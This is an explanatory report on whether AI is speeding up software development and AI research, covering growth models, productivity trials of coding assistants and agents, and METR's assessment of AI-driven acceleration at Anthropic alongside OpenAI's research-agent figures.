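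The history of computers supports an elasticity of substitution below 1 between computing power and other inputs. Jones points out that we are not 100 million times as productive as people were in the 1970s, even though a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as they had. The share of national income that goes to owners of computers has also fallen, from a peak of about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, its enormous growth should have raised that share.

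The 2% figure is a one-time gain in an economy where nobody changes jobs and software produces no new ideas. To study growth over time, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation leads to more ideas, and ideas to more automation. They simulate two futures:

| | AI continues past trends | All machines improve as fast as computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
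| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Effect on income | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

Growth accelerates in both futures, but slowly, because people still do some of the essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti regard the two as extremes and expect a mixture.

### How fast machines could take over the remaining tasks

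A blog essay, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), raises several objections to an earlier draft of the paper. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but companies would have strong reasons to focus on the tasks holding them back. The model also has a single stock of ideas, so discoveries about AI can't speed up AI research in particular. And the data cover decades in which AI could do very little, so they may contain little information about changes in the last few years.

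The essay's most important suggestion is to count AI as digital labour. In the model, growth is held back because the supply of human work grows slowly. If companies can invest in AI workers as they invest in machines, the supply of labour for many of the tasks humans do could grow quickly. The essay concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them. Digital labour would also help only with tasks that software can do. Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting human tasks include running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring an old building, but AI research has few tasks of that kind.

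Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI is automating the tasks in AI research, using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Assuming that AI can do all tasks up to a certain length, Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

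METR found that the time horizon doubled every 131 days from 2023. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. With a fixed supply of chips, the share of work that needs people would halve about every seven months. Jones and Tonetti estimate that private business as a whole automates 1.7% of its remaining tasks each year, a rate that would halve them in about 40 years. This difference in speed matters far more to a forecast for AI research than the exact value of σ.

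The seven-month figure depends on Tadepalli's strong assumptions that length alone determines whether AI can do a task, and that working hours in AI research are divided between short and long tasks as they are in METR's collection. But a task that METR can time and score already has a clear goal, so the collection probably contains little of what Brooks called essence. Choosing which of two results to believe might take a researcher only five minutes and still be one of the last things AI learns to do well.

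If the estimates are right, the main limit on an acceleration is probably how quickly AI becomes more efficient at the tasks it can already do, rather than the tasks it can't do. The former was the tighter limit in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. Both conditions for self-sustaining acceleration held in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability that such an acceleration will happen. The calculation leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

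### Computing power for experiments

If AI could do all the thinking in AI research, experiments might become the bottleneck. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power.

The estimate uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If labs responded by buying much more of it per employee, labour and computing power are good substitutes. The estimated σ was 2.58, meaning that a 1% fall in the price of computing power relative to wages led labs to use about 2.6% more of it per employee.

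Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate with a different input, because useful experiments may have to grow as the leading models do. They counted how many experiments a lab could run with its research computing power if each was near the size of the lab's latest models. Computing power became cheaper, but the models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for a fixed recipe.

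If the true value is 2.58, a huge number of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. If it is close to 0, they would soon have nothing useful to do without more large experiments, and runaway progress on a fixed supply of chips would be implausible. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, but this doesn't help much if the value is close to 0. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms improve the leading model and the experiments equally, so a lab that uses the gain to build a more capable model can't run any more experiments at that model's scale.

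The data are too weak to decide between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every lab always used one third as much for research as for training, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much computing power as its final training runs, though the two sources may define research differently. The estimate of σ could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time, though a constant error would not affect it. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

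A rough calculation shows how much the gain in output depends on σ. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. Suppose labour makes up the same share of the cost of AI research, and AI supplies unlimited labour while computing power stays fixed. Research output would not rise at all if σ were 0, would rise by half if it were 0.5, and would rise without limit if it were 2.58.

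### An algorithm with two parts

Work can also stall because AI improves only some of the algorithms that a model needs. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm with two necessary parts, whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the parts, the overall efficiency A follows from

*1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂*

The same share formula applies here, with computing power in place of working hours. In the table, each part uses 50 units at the start, and AI improves only part 2. Overall efficiency is measured relative to the start.

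| Doublings of part 2's efficiency | Cost of part 1 | Cost of part 2 | Overall efficiency | Overall gain from another 1% improvement in part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 1.6 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 50 | 6.25 | 1.78 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 50 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.001% |

After ten doublings, part 2 is about a thousand times as efficient, but the whole algorithm is only twice as efficient. AI might make the doublings come faster and faster for a while, which would look like the start of runaway progress. But each doubling improves the whole algorithm less than the one before, so the result is only one of the temporary "growth spurts" that Cunningham and colleagues expect. Progress picks up again if AI learns to improve part 1.

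Experience with earlier programming tools suggests that AI will help most where checking results takes little compute, such as making a finished model run at lower cost. It may help less with new model designs, which take a lot of compute to test. That would be a serious limitation, because much of the past efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues found came from a new design, the transformer.

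### Why the gain could come late and suddenly

The formula that predicts small gains from early automation also predicts large gains near the end. If the tasks are needed in fixed proportions, output can rise to at most 2 times its original level when machines do half the tasks, 10 times when they do 90%, and 100 times when they do 99%. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the limit, as does going from zero to 50%.

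If machines take over another ten percentage points of the tasks every year, the limit on total output rises by 11% in the first year and 25% in the sixth. It doubles in the ninth year and disappears in the tenth, when no tasks are left for people. Someone extrapolating from the first five years would not predict these last two changes.

The rise is sudden only if the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first. If machines instead take over a tenth of the remaining tasks each year, the limit grows by a steady 11% a year. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them. Jones and Tonetti simulate futures in which machines eventually do every task, all but a vanishing share, or all but 3%. When AI follows past trends, incomes in these futures are indistinguishable for the next 75 years and then diverge enormously. Small gains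 from automation so far are therefore weak evidence against a large gain later.

Raising the limit does not guarantee that output will reach it. Consider a lab with 100 researchers and enough chips to run AI systems that do the work of another 900. With a fixed recipe, output doubles when AI can do half the tasks and rises tenfold when it can do 90%, at which point the researchers and the AI systems are all fully occupied. When AI can do 99%, the formula's limit is a hundredfold gain, but output stays at ten times the original level because the lab still has the labour of only 1,000 researchers. Tadepalli compares more efficient AI to population growth because, when the number of chips is fixed, automating more tasks spreads the same AI labour more thinly, and only greater efficiency adds to it.

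## How much have code completion and coding agents raised software output?

With AI tools, programmers write far more code than before but release only somewhat more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate that the tools of 2022 to 2025 together multiplied the lines of code a developer writes by 17, but the number of releases by only 1.3. In trials of early code completion, developers finished about a quarter more tasks in their ordinary jobs, and completed one set exercise in less than half the time. In early 2025, a group of experienced developers worked more slowly with AI but believed they were faster. Agents have improved since then, and at one company that set out to double its output, they seem to have raised it by about half. Some teams report that agents help them improve their own tools faster and faster, but these reports are hard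 to check.

### From menus to agents

Code completion began without AI. Since the 1990s, code editors have offered menus of valid names. When a programmer types the name of a list followed by a dot, the editor shows the operations available for lists. This saves typing and prevents misspellings, but the programmer still has to know which operation the program needs. In the late 2010s, some editors began listing first the name that programmers usually chose in similar places, based on patterns learned from existing code.

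GitHub Copilot, which came out in June 2022, used a language model to suggest whole lines and functions. Unlike earlier completion menus, which list only names that exist, a language model can suggest code that is wrong, so the programmer has to read each suggestion before accepting it. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, programmers could also describe a problem to a chat assistant in English, but they usually had to copy the answer into the program themselves and run it to see whether it worked.

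Agents took over these steps in 2025. Some edit files and run tests while the developer watches and approves the changes. Others work alone on a task and return a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they become part of the program. Many products can work either way.

| Tool | What the software does | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Menu of valid names | Lists names that exist | Chooses a name and writes everything else |
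| Learned completion | Proposes the next lines | Decides what the code should do and checks each suggestion |
| Chat assistant | Writes or explains a piece of code on request | Describes the problem, fits the answer into the program and tests it |
| Supervised agent | Edits several files, runs tests and corrects errors | Sets the task, watches and approves changes |
| Autonomous agent | Completes a task and submits a pull request | Chooses the tasks, reviews the results and decides what to release |

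### The first trials of completion

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues report what they believe was the first controlled experiment of this kind with professional programmers. In May and June 2022 they recruited 95 freelancers, gave 45 access to Copilot and asked everyone to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Participants received a skeleton program and 12 tests that their code had to pass. They earned up to $160 if they finished within half an hour and as little as $20 if they took more than two and a half hours.

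Participants who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8%, so the Copilot users were about 2.3 times as fast. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 21% to 89% less time, or about 1.3 to 9 times as fast. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. The exercise also suited the tool. Many programmers have written web servers, so the model had presumably learned from many examples, and participants didn't have to understand a large existing program or agree with colleagues on what to build.

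Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied Copilot in everyday work at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large, unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the experiments themselves and gave a random group of developers access before the others. Across 4,867 developers, access to Copilot increased the number of completed tasks by 26%. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%, and results varied between the companies. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it.

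The field experiments are a better guide to ordinary programming than the web server task, because their developers also had to deal with meetings, old code and colleagues. We would expect the smaller gain in the field if completion helps mainly with typing code and a typical job includes a lot of other work.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

By contrast, in a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). The sixteen developers listed tasks they intended to do in their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. On average, the developers overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points, so they thought it had made them roughly 20% faster.

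These developers were working on code they knew well, so an assistant could presumably help them less than it had helped freelancers starting from a template. The choice of tasks may also have affected the result. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they didn't submit tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The participant also thought that models released since the study needed much less guidance, and that people should not cite the result for long.

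METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the trial alone can't establish that AI helped.

METR nevertheless thinks that AI did help and that its figures are probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially as METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another submitted tasks but completed none of those that METR had said to do without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble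 saying how long they had spent on each task.

An invented example shows how much this selection can lower the measured saving. A developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to two hours each and doesn't help with the other six, so the total falls from 100 hours to 68, a saving of 32%. If she submits the six and only one of the four to the trial, the submitted work falls from 70 hours to 62, and the measured saving is 11%.

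*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. With values chosen to favour large speed-ups, it estimates an overall speed-up of 20%, which is not meant as a best guess. This suggests that the experiment could have missed a useful gain because of selection, but for the gain to be very large, AI would have to help much more with the missing work than these values assume.

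### What programmers report about themselves

Surveys give larger estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and company founders. The median answer was that AI tools made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

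METR considers value the better measure. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data in an hour instead of a week. But if the dashboard isn't important to the project and she would never have built it by hand, the project has gained little.

The people who answered may also be unusual. METR found many of them through GitHub, academic directories and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR looked more closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect published work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

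People sometimes underestimate how much a tool helps. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, participants who used Copilot estimated that it raised productivity by 35%, less than the measured effect. The control group, which had only watched a one-minute video about the tool, gave the same average estimate, so using Copilot for an hour apparently did little to improve people's judgement of how much it helped.

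Surveys are the most common way to measure developers' productivity, according to a review cited in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of how Microsoft introduced two agents. The study cautions that what developers report may not match what they ship.

### From lines of code to releases

To measure how AI tools affect developers' output, Demirer and colleagues combined public records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's internal data on the use of AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed afterwards. Using the previous year avoids comparing adopters with people who were secretly using AI too.

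The study's main measure is the commit, a saved group of related changes to a program. After about five to seven months, code completion had raised commits by 36% and supervised agents had raised them by 109%. Autonomous agents added another 34% of the developer's original number of commits. Together, these add up to the study's headline increase of about 180%. Releases, the packaged versions that developers make available to users, rose much less. The table shows output as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools.

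| | Code completion | Supervised agents | All tools together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Pull requests and projects fall in between, at 2.5 and 1.5 times for all tools together. Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of stages, where each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort such as reviewing and planning. Their estimates fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code substitutes poorly for that effort. If code and human effort started out equally important at some stage, even unlimited code would raise that stage's output by only 26%.

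The method probably makes the gains look larger than they are, partly because Demirer and colleagues average the percentage changes of individual developers, and less active developers gained most. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their total commits rise by only 11%.

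Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with two products that contain no AI. Commits rose by 14% after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid version of the website, and by 23% after they began to use Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any computer. Docker may save some work, but a GitHub Pro subscription should not make anyone write much more code. Part of the 36% for code completion could therefore reflect busy periods, though such periods could hardly explain the much larger effect of supervised agents.

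Counting releases can also miss progress, because each release might contain more or better features. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at whether people used the new software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and more slowly on Google Play, with little change on the download site SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, estimated from ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest number of users. They may be worse than earlier apps, or people may not have discovered them yet. These figures don't cover software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses.

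### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the program) per person within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

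Pull requests per active developer at one company rose from about 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of this growth may have had nothing to do with AI, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI. To account for other changes at the company, they used coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months as a comparison group. They estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Only about 12% of that gain came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

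Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, give gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time, but the estimated gain depends on the method.

He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, the opposite of what would be expected if developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests for new features rose 2.1-fold and those for bug fixes 2.6-fold, though it is unclear whether the fixes dealt with old bugs or with new ones in AI-written code.

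The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but in older ones it was 12% and not statistically significant. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers working on their own established projects.

The extra output also required more spending and more code review. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, so the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled each reviewer's load. The company handled the extra load mainly by letting AI review the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%.

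The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, so quality did not drop suddenly, but code that is hard to maintain could take years to cause trouble. The researchers consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than to an industry average because conditions at the company were so favourable. In a study they cite, 16,223 Microsoft engineers submitted about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most, though engineers may use AI more when they have more to do.

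### One team's hours at each stage

To illustrate where the gain goes, the table shows how many hours an invented team might spend on each new feature as it adopts each kind of tool. The team starts at 100 hours per feature.

| Hours per feature | Menus | Learned completion | Chat assistant | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to build | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
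| Writing code | 40 | 28 | 24 | 10 | 4 |
| Testing and fixing | 15 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Reviewing | 10 | 11 | 11 | 18 | 24 |
| Releasing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 89 | 82 | 71 | 69 |
| Features, relative to the start | 1 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.41 | 1.45 |

In the last column, the team spends a tenth of the original time writing code but delivers only 45% more features. Deciding what to build takes as long as before and now accounts for almost half the work. Reviewing takes more than twice as long because people have to understand code that none of them wrote. Moving from supervised to autonomous agents saves eight hours of coding and testing but adds six hours of reviewing.

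The team could save time by reviewing less. If it spent only ten hours reviewing each feature, as it did at the start, a feature would take 55 hours and output would rise to 1.82 times the original level. A manager who counts features would see a big improvement and would not notice until later if more faults were getting through. If customers don't use the product more than before, the extra features have so far brought them little benefit.

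### Why the share of code written by AI is not uplift

Companies often describe their progress with AI by the share of code it writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In June 2025, when the share had passed 30%, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Google estimated AI had increased its engineering speed by about 10%.

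The two measures differed widely at the company that He and colleagues studied. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, but output had only doubled. It would have risen tenfold if people had kept writing as many pull requests as before and AI had added the rest. Developers had previously written about 21 each per month. In April 2026 there were 44 per developer, about 40 from AI and 4 from people, so AI had replaced about 17 that people would otherwise have written and added about 23.

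The share of suggestions that programmers accept can be a misleading measure of productivity. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), which uses GitHub's own data, reports that Copilot users accepted about 30% of its suggestions, "representing real productivity gains". But accepted suggestions can include a line that would have taken three seconds to type, or a whole function that the programmer then spends ten minutes correcting.

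Compilers would also score very highly on this measure, since they now produce nearly all the machine code that computers run. Once a share is close to 100%, it can hardly rise further, even if the tool keeps improving. The share does show how much of the writing people have handed over, which matters for security and for how well they understand their own programs.

### Teams that use agents to improve their own tools

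*Hyperproductivity*, an essay in the online newsletter Second Thoughts, describes teams that spend much of their time using AI to improve their AI tools. They report productivity gains that grow every week, with no sign of a limit.

The entrepreneur Jesse Vincent, for example, built a tool called Superpowers on top of Claude Code. It contains written instructions, or "skills", that make the agent ask questions, write a plan and test its code before continuing. One of the first skills he added explains how to create more skills. When Vincent describes a new skill, Claude writes it, then tries a sample task with and without the skill to check that it helps. The Microsoft engineer Brian Krabach similarly uses his toolkit, Amplifier, to improve Amplifier itself.

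These tools help improve themselves, as compilers do, in a loop close to what Engelbart wanted for his team. But testing that a new skill works doesn't show that the next one will take less time to build or bring a larger gain. The essay also describes Liu Xiaopai, a Chinese programmer who reports earning more than $1 million a year from one or two dozen products he runs mostly alone. His income suggests that an individual can do very well with agents, but it gives little evidence of whether the gains compound.

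To measure compounding, researchers would need to keep the underlying AI model fixed and see whether a team improves its tools faster with each round. If the model changes during the test, the team's progress might come from the developer's improvements to the model. The field studies were not designed for this, but they contain some relevant evidence.

At the company studied by He and colleagues, the gain was 1.51 times after three months of AI use, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine. Developers may have been getting better at using AI or building better tools around it, but new models also came out in the same months. The researchers tried to separate the two effects by looking for jumps after each release, and as a check they added a fake release in August 2025. The fake release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so the method couldn't separate the effect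 of better models from that of the general growth in AI use.

Demirer and colleagues found stronger signs that the models were responsible. They followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The effect on these users' commits fell after the initial excitement, stayed fairly level for months and then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Early users of Copilot in 2022, whose model did not change significantly during the period studied, showed no such rise. If users' own learning and tools were compounding strongly, the effect would probably have grown between model releases too.

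Respondents to METR's survey expect the gains from AI to grow more slowly. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable a year later, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. That is an increase of 54% in the first year and an expected 25% in the second.

An AI company can sell a better model and also use it to build the next one, so gains could compound there even if they don't within an ordinary software team. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the strength of this loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. By their calculation, progress would accelerate by itself if each additional point made AI research and development at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at around 9% per point. This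 estimate relies on the uplift that AI engineers report, so the true figure is lower if they overestimate it, as the developers in METR's 2025 study did.

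## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic. METR studied the company for eleven weeks and concluded in November 2026 that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because its staff use AI. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version of the study. At OpenAI, agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but people still supply most of the main ideas. By a rough estimate, the feedback from AI to AI research was still too weak in September 2026 to make the acceleration self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

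### What METR found at Anthropic

Most of the evidence about AI's effect on AI research comes from the companies that sell AI. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR could see Anthropic's scores for unreleased models, records of training runs and algorithmic efficiency, and figures on staff, code and spending on agents. It also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

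The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like Epoch's original, it uses a statistical method that places models on a single scale even if they took different tests. According to hugobowne's online notes on Epoch AI, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

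Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR combined this with evidence it could not publish, and judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

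The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternative analyses, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

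METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the reason Anthropic's models began improving faster. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and calls this number very uncertain. Anthropic's pace rose to 1.9 times the old rate. If AI caused 80% of that 0.9 increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, and everything else alone to about 1.2 times. METR thinks that other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

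AI mostly sped up the work by assisting people. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training. Some researchers told METR they saw early signs of such contributions.

Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, employees using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that figure. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

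In May, before this assessment, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a similar staff survey. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because too few people had answered, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also refused a few of METR's requests for data. METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal.

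Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and might help other developers go faster. He wrote in his full reply, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

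METR names several ways it may have overestimated the acceleration. The index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, where progress may be faster than elsewhere. METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If it was 20% below normal, for example, the current pace is only about 1.5 times normal. But METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects.

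METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. The assessment is still more independent than anything else available from inside a leading AI company. But it covers only one company, and the lowest of METR's alternative estimates, 1.1, would mean hardly any acceleration.

### Why other measures show a smaller change

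In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

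The August statement and METR's November finding conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic was estimating the effect of AI alone, while METR's 1.9 includes every cause. METR's estimate for AI alone, about 1.7, is also below 2. METR also had two more months of data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

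Newer models also raise the estimate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic's September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 or more. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these models finished training between July and October.

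Outsiders see an acceleration late because companies finish models before they release them. In an invented example, a company's models gain 10 points a year on some index until October 2025 and 19 points a year after that. The company releases each model six months after finishing it. By October 2026, outsiders have seen only half a year of the faster growth. The released models have gained 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 points over the previous 12 months, so growth appears to have sped up by a factor of 1.45 instead of 1.9.

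Epoch AI's own index shows even less change. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI tracks leading models with an internal version of the index and gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% more. Both figures appear in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.

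| Estimate | Models | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, main analysis | Anthropic's, including unreleased ones | Since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times as fast |
| METR, alternative analysis | All developers' | Same comparison | 1.4 times as fast |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 documentation | Anthropic's, without the newest unreleased ones | Autumn 2026 estimate | 1.7 times as fast |
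| Epoch AI | Best available from any developer | Since late 2024 | 14 points a year |
| OpenAI | Leading models it tracks | Since August 2025 | 16.4 points a year |

Epoch's index follows whichever company is ahead, so one company can speed up without changing the trend much. Suppose Anthropic's models had gained 8 points a year while the best models from any company gained 14. If Anthropic then doubled its pace to 16, it would start to catch up. Once it took the lead, the frontier would speed up only slightly, from 14 points a year to 16. Anthropic's real scores on Epoch's scale may not fit this pattern, but the example shows that METR and Epoch could both be right.

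The results also depend on when a comparison starts. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI progress from 2023 onwards and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of them. The change seems to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. They brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. A comparison that starts in late 2024 leaves out most of the slower period, so later growth looks steadier. Since a new kind of model may be enough to double the pace of progress, a later doubling does not by itself show that AI is doing the research.

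### What OpenAI's agents do, and who has the ideas

OpenAI has published two sets of internal measurements. In the first, *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its figures for code and experiments.

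The second set, published in November and also titled *Research acceleration*, covers how often agents finish a task without help. The estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varies even more with the type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from the ixbt article.

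| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
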